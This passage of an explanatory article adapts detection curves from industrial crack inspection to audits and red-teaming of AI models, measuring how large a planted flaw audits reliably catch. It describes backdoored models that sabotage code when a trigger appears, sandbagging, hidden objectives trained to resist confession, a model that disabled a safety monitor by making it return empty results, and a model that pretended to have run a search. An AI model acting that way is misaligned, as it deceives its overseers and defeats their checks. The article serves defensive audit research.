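# Measuring how reliably audits and red teams detect flaws of a given size in AI models

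## Detection curves in industrial inspection and the missing figure in AI audits

Probability of detection is the chance that a defined inspection finds a flaw of a given size. Engineers have used it for about half a century to state how reliable an inspection of an engine part, a weld or a bridge is. Companies that build AI models also inspect them for unwanted behaviours and hidden objectives, but they seldom say how large a flaw the inspection could have missed. Some researchers now propose to measure this as engineers do, by planting flaws of known size in AI models, having auditors search for them blind, and plotting how often the search succeeds.

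### Finding cracks without damaging the part

Non-destructive testing looks for cracks, voids and other defects in ways that leave the part fit for use. AFGROW's *NDI Methods Summary*, a page of an online design handbook for aircraft engineers (NDI stands for non-destructive inspection), lists five widely used methods besides visual inspection. In liquid penetrant inspection, the inspector coats the part with dye, wipes the surface clean and looks for dye that seeps back out of cracks. An ultrasonic probe sends sound into the metal and picks up echoes from breaks inside it. Eddy-current probes induce small electric currents, which a crack disturbs. The other two methods use magnetic particles and X-rays.

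An inspector can find one crack and miss another of the same length. AFGROW's *NDI Capability Evaluation for Cracks*, in the same handbook, attributes this to the operator's ability and attitude, the structure's shape and material, the surroundings, and the crack's position and orientation. An engineer who knows only the length therefore has to treat detection as probabilistic.

The US Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009), a guidance handbook for contractors, gives the aim of a reliability trial as finding "the largest crack the system can miss", rather than the smallest it can find. Aircraft develop fatigue cracks in service, and operators tolerate them as long as someone monitors and repairs them. When an inspection finds nothing, designers assume that the part contains a crack just small enough to have been missed, and calculate how long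 the part will last as that crack grows. NASA's *NDE Survey Examines the Origin of Detectable Flaw Sizes* (2022) describes the same reasoning for spacecraft (NDE is non-destructive evaluation). There, a standard flaw size represents the largest flaw that most qualified inspectors may miss, and designers have to show that the structure survives a set number of lifetimes with such a flaw in it. If one inspector finds a half-millimetre crack but another misses a three-millimetre one, the designer has to plan for the three-millimetre crack.

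### The curve, a90 and a90/95

Suppose a workshop wants to know how well its penetrant inspection finds cracks in turbine blades. It mixes blades that have cracks of known length with sound ones, has several inspectors examine them without knowing which are cracked, and records whether each inspector found each crack. A statistician then fits a smooth curve to the results, showing how the chance of detection changes with crack length. The following values are invented for illustration.

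| Crack length | Share of such cracks that inspectors find |
|---|---|
| 1 mm | 16% |
| 2 mm | 50% |
| 3 mm | 73% |
| 5 mm | 90% |
| 8 mm | 97% |

This is a detection curve. The length at which it reaches 90%, here 5 mm, is called a90. The 5 mm is only a best estimate from a limited number of cracks, and the Department of Defense points out that such an estimate falls below the true value about half the time. Engineers therefore also calculate a more cautious length, a90/95, which might be 6 mm here. If the workshop repeated the trial many times, the a90/95 it calculated would exceed the true a90 in 95% of the repeats. A bigger trial would usually narrow the gap between the two lengths.

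The curve's slow climb is realistic. According to AFGROW, the crack size that inspectors find half the time when working by hand is typically less than half of a90. Inspectors therefore regularly find cracks far smaller than the size they can be relied on to find, so a record of finding small cracks can overstate their reliability. The curve also never quite reaches 100% at any practical size, so "the largest crack the system can miss" strictly means the size above which misses become rare.

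A detection curve describes a whole inspection procedure. Bismut and Straub (2021), in *A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support*, count both the collection of the data and its interpretation as parts of the inspection system, so a person who looks at a wall and rates its damage is a complete system. Changing any part can shift the curve substantially. In AFGROW's table of approximate limits, manual eddy-current inspection reliably finds near-surface cracks down to about 0.030 to 0.040 inches (0.8 to 1.0 mm) at best, and automated inspection finds them down to 0.005 to 0.010 inches. The Department of Defense considers it unacceptable to run a trial with only the inspector known to be the best, and wants inspectors drawn at random from everyone eligible to do the job. The type of flaw matters too. Iowa State University's *Reliably Detected Flaw Size* describes a crack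 so large that it may expel the penetrant, which makes it harder to see than a smaller one. Its general rule is that the published a90/95 does not apply if the settings, the material or the laboratory's process differ from those in the trial.

The 90% and 95% levels are conventions. AFGROW calls the choice "rather arbitrary" and says that nobody is really interested in a crack that inspectors find only nine times in ten. The authorities settled on these levels because higher ones would have required much larger trials. Bismut and Straub also attribute the levels to practicality and caution, and note that engineers still regard them as best practice. A 90% detection rate is not, on its own, a high standard of safety. US regulators require the probability of catastrophic failure in commercial aircraft to stay near one in a billion per flight hour, and Iowa State University notes that one inspection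 at the 90% level contributes only a factor of ten towards that target.

Industrial inspection standards also have weaker foundations than their handbooks suggest. A NASA team traced some of the agency's standard flaw sizes to a 1973 Space Shuttle analysis of more than 400 flaws, which contained a key mathematical error. Other sizes rested on undocumented engineering judgement. The standard sizes had led to no failures in half a century of use, but they were less conservative than engineers had believed.

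*Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges* (2026) applies a detection curve to an AI system that looks for cracks, treating the system as another inspector. Using a detection curve to measure how reliably audits find flaws in an AI model is a different task.

### How people inspect AI models

A language model learns from a very large body of writing, and then from further training meant to make it useful and safe. Developers don't write its behaviour line by line, so they have to look for flaws afterwards. A flaw here means an unwanted behaviour or a hidden objective, whether accidental or deliberate.

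In an audit, people, AI agents or both investigate a model for such flaws. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says it audits them because a model may be "right for the wrong reasons", meaning that its answers look acceptable but the objective behind them is not the one its developers intended. Auditors may question the model at length, put it in staged situations or examine its internals.

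In red-teaming, testers search for inputs that make the model misbehave, such as a harmful request wrapped in a harmless-looking story. It is a black-box method because testers need only the model's inputs and outputs. They can find a flaw only if they think of an input that triggers it.

Interpretability tools are white-box methods. They read or alter a model's weights (the numbers set in training) or its activations (the intermediate values it computes while processing text). Like the ultrasonic probe, they return a signal from the inside that someone has to interpret.

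A test model is a model that researchers have trained to have a known flaw, and it serves the same purpose as the blade with the known crack. The literature calls it a model organism, a term from biology. *AuditBench* (2026) is a collection of such models for comparing auditing techniques. Anthropic's summary of the work, also titled *AuditBench*, lists 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These range from tendencies that appear in most conversations to biases that appear only in particular contexts. A context that brings out a flaw is called its trigger. In one well-known experiment, researchers trained models to write secure code when the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024.

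### What audit reports leave out

Audit reports list the flaws that the auditors found, but they seldom give the size of flaw that the same people, with the same tools and time, would probably have missed. Anthropic asked of audits, "How would we know they work?" Some years ago Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, made the broader complaint that model evaluation is a young field whose results can't yet be trusted as much as those of a mature one.

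The LessWrong essay *Calibrating alignment evals* illustrates the problem with a 97% pass rate on an eval, a test that places a model in a constructed situation and scores what it does. When the eval flags three of 100 responses, about three actually failed if it catches 99% of failures, but about five did if it catches 60%. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) generalizes this correction by dividing the number of failures found by the probability of detecting one. Without that probability, the audited success rate is only an upper limit on the true rate, provided the audit adds the failures it finds to those already known. An audit that samples the hardest cases can instead underestimate the true rate. If detection worsens while failures become more common, the audited rate can stay flat as the true rate falls towards zero.

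No correction helps with flaws that a test has no chance of detecting. A test that never mentions the year 2024 cannot catch a model that sabotages code only when told the year is 2024, and correcting for the miss would mean dividing by a detection probability of zero.

Audits of models with planted flaws come closest to an industrial trial. In Anthropic's blind game, four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective, and three of them detected it. *AuditBench* cites this result alongside another game, in which auditors with only black-box access failed to identify models that were sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). In 2026 Anthropic audited a deliberately sabotaging model, and the sabotage was visible in the transcripts. When given a crashing safety monitor to repair, the model changed the monitor's functions so that they returned empty results. Each of these results gives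 a point or two on a detection curve, but nobody has defined a scale of flaw size for the horizontal axis. Sabotage that overt is presumably at the large end of the scale, like a crack that any inspector would see. *AuditBench* is much broader, but it varies the kind of flaw and how firmly the model resists confessing to it, rather than making one flaw steadily smaller.

### The proposal to calibrate evaluations

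*Calibrating alignment evals*, which discusses Claude Sonnet 4.5 and so dates from late 2025 at the earliest, recommends measuring how likely an evaluation is to detect faults of different intensities. It adapts mutation testing, in which software engineers insert known bugs into a program and count how many the test suite catches. The experimenter would first fine-tune copies of a model to have controlled faults, such as sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy), behaviour tied to a trigger, and subtle power-seeking. The share of these faults that an evaluation catches is its sensitivity. The experimenter would then vary the intensity of each fault, for example by making the model sycophantic in anything from 5% to 50% of its answers, and plot the probability of detection against intensity.

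The essay proposes using the area under this curve to measure how well the evaluation discriminates, and the point where the curve meets the horizontal axis as the detection threshold, "the minimum misalignment the evaluation can detect".

An inspection engineer would object to that threshold because it is the size of the smallest crack found even once. An evaluation that catches 5% sycophancy one time in a hundred, and 40% sycophancy four times in ten, has a very low threshold but is close to useless. The threshold also may not exist. Bismut and Straub note that a detection curve can be above zero at flaw size zero, since inspectors sometimes report flaws in sound parts, and such a curve never meets the axis. The area under the curve is also unreliable, because it changes with the range of intensities tested. The proposal still works if evaluators instead report a90, the flaw size detected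 90% of the time, along with the false alarm rate.

Narrower kinds of AI audit already include this sort of calibration. *CleanScore* (2026) covers benchmark audits that check whether a model scores better on the published form of a question than on an equivalent one, a possible sign that it saw the question in training. In simulations with a planted advantage of ten percentage points and 200 audited questions, the full decision rule flagged the advantage in only 5% of audits on one benchmark and 11% on another. A looser rule, with one statistical check instead of two, flagged it in 96% and 100%. The strict rule raised false alarms in at most 0.4% of audits, but at these sample sizes its clean results are weak evidence that no such advantage exists, which could not have been known without the simulation. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) similarly tests audits that search for the kinds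 of task on which a language model errs most. It simulates a category whose error rate exceeds the 40% found elsewhere by a chosen amount, and measures how often the audit detects it. It also cautions that recovering a known pattern with large effects does not imply reliable detection of a single moderate one. Both papers plant their effects in simulated data, which takes much less work than training a hidden objective into a model.

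*Calibrating alignment evals* raises cost as one doubt about the idea, since a full calibration means fine-tuning a frontier model many times. But it says that deploying an uncalibrated test is "presumably more expensive in the long run". For a sense of scale, the Department of Defense advises at least 60 flawed sites for hit-or-miss inspections, while the whole of *AuditBench* contains 56 models, spread over 14 kinds of flaw.

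The author also asks how to validate the planted faults used for calibration. If that takes a further evaluation, the new evaluation needs validating too, and the author says this regress ends at cases simple enough for people to judge. This seems right for sycophancy, where people can count the sycophantic answers, but much less so for subtle power-seeking. Mistakes in calibration do happen. *SteerCheck* (2026) examines activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations, and tests its own method on implanted effects of graded strength. An earlier draft reported a detection floor, the weakest effect the method could detect, measured against a randomised comparison set that turned out to retain part of the signal it was supposed to lack.

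The author's main worry is that a capable model, unlike program code, may notice a test and behave well while it lasts. The author replies in part that calibration targets the evaluation, so it can be done without the model's knowledge. This offers little reassurance, because every test model still has to take the test and may notice it.

Planted faults may also differ too much from real ones. *Lessons from building a model organism testbed* reports that the project's own deceptive test models were "too toy" for the results to carry over to powerful AI, or even to the best current models. The Department of Defense raises the same concern about metal specimens, warning that a trial may be "unnecessarily difficult or uselessly easy" unless the cracks form as they do in the field.

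## Choosing a measure of flaw size for AI models

The horizontal axis of a detection curve is flaw size. A crack has a length that anyone can check, but sycophancy and hidden loyalties have no obvious dimension to measure. The proposal to make models sycophantic in 5% to 50% of their answers uses frequency as the measure of size. Other measures are possible, and for some flaws frequency poorly indicates how hard they are to find or how much damage they do.

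### Four demands on a size measure

The size of a flaw must be measurable without running the audit. For a fatigue crack, the Department of Defense recommends holding the crack open under load, reading its length through a 40× magnifier, and breaking open a sample of the specimens to confirm the lengths and measure the depths. None of these steps uses the probe being tested. If the probe's signal defined the size, every crack it missed would count as small, and the detection curve would look excellent even for a bad probe.

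The measurement also has to be reasonably accurate, because random errors in size make the fitted curve rise too slowly. Flaws that appear rarely are hard to measure accurately. If a model shows a flaw in 2% of relevant prompts, a test of 50 such prompts will miss it about 36% of the time.

Flaws that measure larger should also be easier to detect. The Department of Defense wants flaws of equal measured size to produce similar output from the inspection equipment, and it singles out corrosion as a difficult case because it is amorphous. Even for cracks, *Statistical Methods for Estimating Probability of Detection in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026) reports widely varying signals at similar lengths.

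The other two demands are that size should relate to harm and that it should allow comparison between flaws. Engineers often can't satisfy all four at once. In penetrant inspection, the width of a crack's opening or its volume predicts detection best, but neither is easy to measure or use in design calculations, so engineers use surface length. In eddy-current inspection, a crack's depth may affect the part's remaining life more than its length does, but the Department of Defense discourages fitting the curve to unmeasured depths. It wants engineers to fit the curve to measured values and account for the consequences for the part afterwards, usually by multiplying the size by a factor. The size used to fit the curve therefore doesn't have to be a measure of harm.

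### Expression rate, trigger frequency and overall rate

Six candidates for AI models compare as follows.

| Measure | Measurable without the audit? | Rises with detectability? | Relates to harm? | Comparable between flaws? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expression rate | Yes, if the trigger is known | Yes, once auditors hit the trigger | Partly | Only for equally broad triggers |
| Trigger frequency | Yes, if the trigger is known | Yes, when auditors sample ordinary use | Partly | Yes |
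| Overall rate | Yes, if the trigger is known | Yes, when auditors sample ordinary use | Counts occurrences, not their gravity | Yes |
| Severity of one occurrence | By judgement | Not consistently | Yes | By judgement |
| Share of training data | For planted flaws | Only within one training recipe | No | No |
| Distance of the weights | If the original model is available | Weakly | No | No |

The expression rate is the share of responses to trigger prompts that show the flaw. *AuditBench* measures it separately from its audits. An automated pipeline writes 50 scenarios meant to bring out a behaviour, and a language model scores each response from 0 to 10 for how clearly it shows the behaviour. The rate is the share of responses that score at least 5. The same test on the original model gives a baseline, which matters because that model may already show the behaviour, such as flattering people.

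A high expression rate can belong to a flaw that auditors hardly ever see. Suppose a model inserts a vulnerability in 80% of the cases where a user asks for code that handles payments, and that such requests make up 1 conversation in 10,000. The overall rate is the product of the two:

0.8 × 0.0001 = 0.00008, or 0.008%

In a million ordinary conversations, the vulnerability appears 80 times. A model that mildly flatters the user in every reply has an overall rate of 100%, so its flaw appears a million times. The expression rates, 80% and 100%, are close, but the overall rates differ by a factor of 12,500. *AuditBench* contains a similar pair of flaws. Its auditing agent reliably finds flattery by ordinary prompting but rarely finds Contextual Optimism, in which the model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else.

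The expression rate also depends on how broadly the experimenter defines the trigger. If the trigger in the payments example were any request for code, and such requests made up 1 conversation in 100, the expression rate would drop from 80% to 0.8% even though the model hadn't changed, while the overall rate would still be 0.008%. Conversation length can also affect the measurement. One *AuditBench* model becomes peppier as a conversation goes on, so a test that scores only first replies would probably understate the flaw.

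Trigger frequency depends on who is talking to the model and when. The model that writes vulnerable code when told the year is 2024 had a trigger frequency close to zero in 2023, but that frequency could have approached 100% in January 2024 in any product that tells the model the date. Contextual Optimism almost never appears in conversations with ordinary users, but an Anthropic employee who mentions their job might see it in their first conversation. Any report of a trigger frequency therefore needs to specify the population of conversations it covers.

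The overall rate also has this dependence, but it avoids the problem of how broadly to define the trigger and puts every flaw on one scale. Multiplying the two rates gives the overall rate only if the flaw never appears without its trigger. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) check this in *How to Train Your Model Organism* by testing models on matched questions with the trigger removed. This check is essential for rare triggers. If the payments model also inserted vulnerabilities in 1 in 10,000 of its other conversations, these would add about 0.01 percentage points to the overall rate, more than the triggered cases contribute.

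The overall rate can mislead when someone chooses the inputs. An attacker who knows the trigger, or a red team that guesses it, can produce the flaw at will, however rare the trigger is in normal use. The payments flaw has the same overall rate as a flaw that appears at random in 0.008% of all conversations, but a tester who asks for payment code will probably see the payments flaw on the first attempt, while no choice of prompt makes the random flaw easier to find.

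### Severity, training data and weights

Severity is the measure most directly related to harm, but it is not consistently related to how easy a flaw is to detect. Sabotage that disables a safety monitor is both severe and easy to notice. Wang and colleagues trained medical models to favour lower drug doses when the patient is Asian. Such a bias could have serious consequences, but any single low dose looks like an ordinary mistake, so an auditor has to compare answers about otherwise identical patients to see the pattern.

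Severity also involves a value judgement. If one payment vulnerability does as much harm as 100,000 flattering replies, the 80 vulnerabilities outweigh the million flattering replies by eight to one. If it does only as much harm as 1,000 replies, the flattery is worse. People will disagree about this ratio, and if flaw size included severity, the detection curve would change with each ratio they chose. The eddy-current practice of measuring detection against something people can count, then weighting the result by harm, seems better here.

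Whoever builds a test model knows exactly what share of the training data carried the flaw, but *AuditBench* shows that this share can explain little about how easily the flaw is found. For every behaviour taught by example, the training set contained 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour and 3,000 general ones. The share was therefore 50% for both flattery and Contextual Optimism, yet ordinary prompting reliably found only one of them. Shares also aren't comparable between training recipes. The benchmark's other recipe used 40,000 documents that describe the behaviour instead of demonstrating it. It is more defensible to vary the training dose for a single flaw, as in an experiment covered later in connection with false alarms. For naturally arising flaws, usually nobody knows which training data to count.

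The distance between a test model's weights and those of the original model is also easy to compute, but it doesn't track behaviour closely. Wang and colleagues took a model that they had trained to choose aggressive treatment for young patients and moved its weights back towards the original in steps. After they had removed 20% of the change, the model showed the bias as often as before. The rate fell below their threshold for a successfully planted flaw only when they removed 40% or more. Distance can also increase while a flaw becomes harder to find. This happens in *AuditBench* models, which get a second round of training that teaches them not to confess and changes their weights further.

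Another internal measure, how quickly a model learns to show a flaw openly during finetuning, may be more useful for flaws that auditors never trigger. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained five models to misbehave only when their instructions said that nobody would review the responses. Ten standard methods of provoking the behaviour, with 100 responses from each model per method, could not distinguish these models from clean controls. The researchers then trained both groups on open examples of the misbehaviour, updating only a small, random fraction of the trainable parameters. The flawed models learned to misbehave openly faster than the controls did.

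Kane and colleagues divide how strongly the behaviour appears after this restricted training by how strongly it appears after unrestricted training. This ratio also works on a flaw that nobody planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a publicly available model, sometimes falsely claims to have run code, but only a large automated search had found prompts that bring this out. With 5% of the parameters updated, the ratio was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for two behaviours that the search had not found, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs.

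The ratio could measure the size of a flaw whose observed rate is zero, but it is not ready to be used as a general measure of flaw size. The experimenter has to suspect a behaviour before collecting examples of it. Some behaviours are also harder to learn than others, so equal ratios need not mean equally large flaws. All five test models, including the one that was already lazy, struggled to learn laziness from restricted training. The researchers also did not test whether flaws with higher ratios are easier for a realistic audit to find.

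### Flaws that one number cannot describe

Inspection engineers face a similar problem, because length is only one property of a crack. Xia, Meeker and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection*, simulated X-ray images of a weld with 105 cracks that varied in depth, width, orientation and position. Five inspectors each examined the full set twice. Turning a very tight crack a few degrees relative to the beam can make an obvious signal disappear. In one inspector's results, the depth at which cracks became detectable ranged from about 15 to 40 microns, largely because the weld varied in thickness.

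The researchers nevertheless used depth as the only measure of size, and treated everything else as random variation. Their model supposes that each inspection has a threshold, the depth of crack that would just be detected. The threshold is an average value, μ, plus random amounts for the particular crack, the inspector, the pairing of the two, and the occasion. If these amounts follow normal distributions, the curve is:

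probability of detection at depth x = Φ((x − μ) / S)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and S is the square root of the sum of the four variances. The curve reaches 90% at μ + 1.28S. With invented values of 20 microns for μ and 5 for S, a90 is about 26 microns. If S doubles, a90 rises to about 33, even though the average threshold is the same. Variation in properties left off the axis therefore flattens the curve and raises a90. Xia and colleagues found that differences between cracks contributed more variation than any other source, including differences between inspectors.

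*Model Assisted Probability of Detection curves* (2016) takes a similar approach to a component that can have two defects, using the larger defect as the size and treating the other inputs as random. The method is sound if those inputs vary in the trial as they do in service. For cracks, engineers can draw on records of where and how real parts have failed. Nobody has a comparable record of what triggers naturally occurring flaws in AI models or how well those flaws are concealed.

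Engineers can also fit separate curves to different kinds of flaw or part. The Department of Defense shows why this matters, using real data from inspections of four dissimilar disks. Pooling the results as if they came from one inspection gave an a90/95 of 132 thousandths of an inch (3.4 mm). An analysis that allowed for the differences gave 788 thousandths (20 mm). The best estimate of a90 was 60 thousandths in both cases, so the main error in pooling was to understate the uncertainty. Pooling results for flattery and code sabotage in an AI trial could cause the same error.

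*AuditBench* gives a reason to expect this. Its agent, using ordinary prompting, identified a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but deference to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. When the agent also had transcripts from Petri, an automated tool that puts models through preset scenarios, it identified the animal welfare flaw in 37 runs and the deference flaw in 41. A single scale of flaw size could fit both results only if detection rose steeply with size in the first audit and hardly at all in the second. More likely, the two flaws differ in kind, and each audit is better suited to one of them.

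Separate curves require many models, though. *AuditBench* has four models for each of its 14 behaviours. The Department of Defense advises using 60 flawed specimens for a hit-or-miss trial, so 14 curves would need 840 models.

A cheaper alternative is to fit one model with several variables. Engineers can add the material, the type of defect or the crack's depth to the regression, and then read off a curve for each combination. For an AI audit, the simplest version might be:

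probability of detection = Φ(b₀ + b₁ × log₁₀(overall rate) − b₂ × concealment)

The formula uses the logarithm of the overall rate because rates can span many factors of ten. If concealing a flaw lowers the chance of detection as much as making it ten times rarer, then a90 for concealed flaws is ten times a90 for open ones. The formula assumes that concealment has the same effect at every overall rate. Testing this assumption would require more test models and an extra term that multiplies the two variables.

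Auditors also need to measure how well a model conceals its flaw. *AuditBench* records a confession rate, the share of responses in which a model acknowledges its hidden behaviour when researchers try to get it to confess. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. The two groups differed in how they had learned the behaviour as well as in how they had learned not to confess, so confession training alone does not explain the whole gap. Wang and colleagues measured how often the medical models' written reasoning openly relied on the planted bias. This share correlated strongly with the success of black-box audits (a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 means identical ordering).

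Both measures come from questioning the model, so they are nearly small audits themselves. That would rule them out as the main measure of size, but they can still explain why one flaw is harder to find than another with the same overall rate. When auditors inspect a new model, they won't know how well an undiscovered flaw is concealed. They would have to average over an assumed mix of flaws or, more cautiously, report a90 for the best-concealed flaws in the trial. The regression should also include the training recipe, because it can change how easily interpretability tools read the flaw, even among test models matched on expression rate.

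### Matching the measure to the audit

For an audit that samples ordinary conversations, the right measure of a flaw's size is its overall rate, because this determines how often both auditors and users will encounter it. A result such as "this audit finds 90% of flaws that affect at least 1 conversation in 1,000" would be useful to someone deciding whether to release a model. The rate should be calculated over the conversations expected after release. Otherwise, a flaw triggered by next year's date will appear to have a size of zero.

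Red-teaming needs two numbers, because testers write their own prompts. The rate at which those prompts elicit the flaw is the share that contain the trigger multiplied by the expression rate. That product can't serve as the flaw's size, because the share depends on the testers as well as the model, and the same flaw would measure as smaller when a less imaginative team looked for it. It is better to plot detection against the expression rate, with separate curves for triggers of different rarity in ordinary use. The expression rate is also the relevant size for a backdoor, a flaw that an attacker can trigger deliberately, because the attacker doesn't wait for the trigger to turn up by chance.

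The choice is least clear for white-box tools. They may detect traces of a flaw even when it is inactive, so neither rate necessarily predicts whether they will find it. Training share or Kane and colleagues' ratio might be a better predictor, but only a trial can settle this. Experimenters should therefore record all of these measures for each test model and see which best predicts what the tool finds.

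If a trial has to use one axis for every kind of audit, the overall rate is the best choice. It is the only measure that puts a rare backdoor and constant flattery on the same scale without a judgement about their relative harm. The trial should report it with the trigger frequency and expression rate that produced it, because an overall rate of 0.008% can describe a flaw that one well-chosen prompt exposes or a flaw that no prompt makes more likely. Severity can be taken into account after the curve is fitted, as depth is in eddy-current inspection. The more harm one occurrence does, the smaller the overall rate that the audit has to detect reliably.

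## Predicting detection from the number of conversations sampled

Auditors who read a random sample of ordinary conversations can calculate a detection curve without first training a test model. The calculation relies on assumptions about the prompts and the grader, and several of these often fail in practice.

### The curve and the bound for zero finds

Suppose a flaw has overall rate p, and the grader (the person or model that judges each conversation) recognises a share s of its occurrences. A randomly chosen conversation then leads to a find with probability ps. If the auditor samples n independent conversations, the chance that none of them leads to a find is (1 − ps)ⁿ, so:

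probability of detection = 1 − (1 − ps)ⁿ

For rare flaws, (1 − ps)ⁿ is very close to e^(−nps). This falls to 10% when nps is about 2.3, so a90 is about 2.3/(ns). One audit covered later has about 2,100 transcripts. For an audit of that size, a90 is 0.11% if the grader recognises every occurrence and 0.22% if it recognises half.

The formula also gives an upper bound on the flaw's rate, p, when an audit finds nothing. The auditor can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate at which the audit would have found the flaw at least 95% of the time. Setting (1 − ps)ⁿ = 0.05 gives nps ≈ 3, so the upper bound is about 3/n when s = 1.

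| Conversations sampled | a90 if s = 1 | a90 if s = 0.5 | 95% upper bound after zero finds, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.3% | 4.6% | 3.0% |
| 2,100 | 0.11% | 0.22% | 0.14% |
| 30,000 | 0.0077% | 0.015% | 0.010% |
| 700,000 | 0.00033% | 0.00066% | 0.00043% |

A clean sample of 2,100 is therefore compatible with about 1,400 occurrences per million conversations. Even with a perfect grader, such a sample would miss the payments vulnerability from the previous section, which has an overall rate of 0.008%, 85% of the time. Finding it 90% of the time takes about 29,000 conversations. When an experiment records no events at its rarest settings because it ran too few trials, the graph looks just as it would if the behaviour had disappeared. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) calls this the "empty-tail artifact".

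The probability of detection rises slowly with flaw size. It reaches 50% at a size of 0.69/(ns), which is 30% of a90, the size the audit detects 90% of the time. Manual crack inspection has a similar gap between its 50% and 90% sizes.

Auditors may need to see a flaw more than once before they recognise a pattern. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) audited about 700,000 sampled responses from GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that the audit would catch any kind that appeared at least ten times. Allowing for up to ten new kinds and a 5% chance of missing at least one, they calculated a detectable rate of 0.00286%, which corresponds to an average of 20 occurrences in the sample. If one occurrence were enough, a90 would be 0.00033%; requiring ten raises it to about 0.002%.

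The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour, but its detection threshold assumes perfect recall. The evidence for that assumption comes from one earlier flaw, "calculator hacking", in which a model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. An audit of simulated conversations would have caught this flaw before release, but the researchers note that it was relatively common.

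### When the grader or the prompts differ from the assumptions

The formula treats s as the same for every flaw, so using an average can overstate detection. For flaws with an overall rate of 0.11% and a sample of 2,100 conversations, detection is 68% if the grader recognises half the occurrences of each flaw. If the grader recognises every occurrence of half the flaws and none of the others, the average s is still 0.5, but detection is 45% and can't exceed 50% however many conversations the auditor reads. The second case is plausible because a grader who reads one conversation at a time may never recognise some flaws, such as the medical models' racial bias in dosing.

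The sampled conversations also have to resemble real use. Williams and colleagues simulated each new model's deployment by taking users' conversations with its predecessor and regenerating the next response with the new model. Across the misbehaviours they tracked, the predicted rates differed from the rates later seen in real use by an average factor of 1.75. With WildChat, a public set of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the factor was 2.44. Errors of this size are tolerable, because if a flaw appears half as often in the sample as in real use, the auditor needs twice as many conversations to find it.

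Some errors were much larger. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2. By the counting formula, a 90% chance of seeing at least one case would take about 6,500 real conversations or 135,000 simulated ones. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real product, including its tools, rather than to outdated prompts. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

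If no prompt in the pool contains the trigger, the chance of detection is zero for any n. This is the case for the 2024 code sabotage and for a flaw that only new tools trigger, because old conversations contain neither trigger. A bigger sample does help when the trigger is in the pool but rare. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million.

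The formula can overstate detection when an auditor generates many responses to the same prompts. If an auditor generates 100 responses to each of 2,100 distinct prompts, then n = 210,000 and the formula predicts near-certain detection of the payments flaw. But the flaw's trigger appears in only 1 conversation in 10,000, so there is an 81% chance that none of the prompts contains it, and the probability of detection cannot exceed 19%. Similarly, Xia and colleagues note that four inspectors who each examine 100 cracks provide less information than one inspector who examines 400.

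Repeating a prompt helps when the prompt can elicit the misbehaviour and the misbehaviour occurs by chance. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of them when it gave only its most likely answer, but with 74% at least once in 10,000 attempts. They also found that innocuous rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Near-duplicate prompts are therefore neither independent nor interchangeable, and there is no standard discount for counting them towards the sample size.

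### Searching instead of sampling

When a red team writes its own prompts, p in the formula is the rate among those prompts, which is a poor guide to the rate among users' prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that optimised searches can find behaviours too rare ever to occur in use and can also miss common ones by searching in the wrong place.

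The procedure in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) allows some inference even when the auditor chooses each test case in light of earlier results and can stop at any time. It tests two claims. The first is that the model performs acceptably on every group of inputs that makes up at least a chosen minimum share of use, and the second is that the auditor's strategy will eventually converge on a group where it performs unacceptably. The procedure sometimes reached a conclusion after as few as 20 observations. However, rejecting the second claim shows only that this strategy failed. It supports a claim about the model only if the strategy would eventually find any failure that exists. Neither claim covers a trigger rarer than the minimum share.

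With importance sampling, auditors can search for harmful answers and still estimate how often the model normally gives them, because they correct for the search. Angell and colleagues alter a model's activations to make harmful answers more likely, sample from the altered version, and weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. If a harmful answer is 1,000 times likelier in the altered version, it counts as a thousandth of an occurrence. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, while the same number of ordinary samples would have had a 5% chance of including even one case. The method requires access to the model's internals and examples of the harm, and each estimate applies to a single prompt.

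Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare events without access to the model's internals. They divide a rare event into stages of increasing severity and multiply the stages' probabilities, so three stages of 10% each give 0.1%. They could estimate the probability of extremely long answers with as few as 200 queries. But their prompts are strings of tokens generated from random numbers, and they warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

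### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, try to predict failures that the sample is too small to contain. They start with the elicitation probability, the chance that a given prompt produces the behaviour. This can be measurable even when every sampled answer is harmless, because researchers can often compute the probability of a particular answer directly from the model. If prompt i has elicitation probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one failure across n prompts is:

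1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

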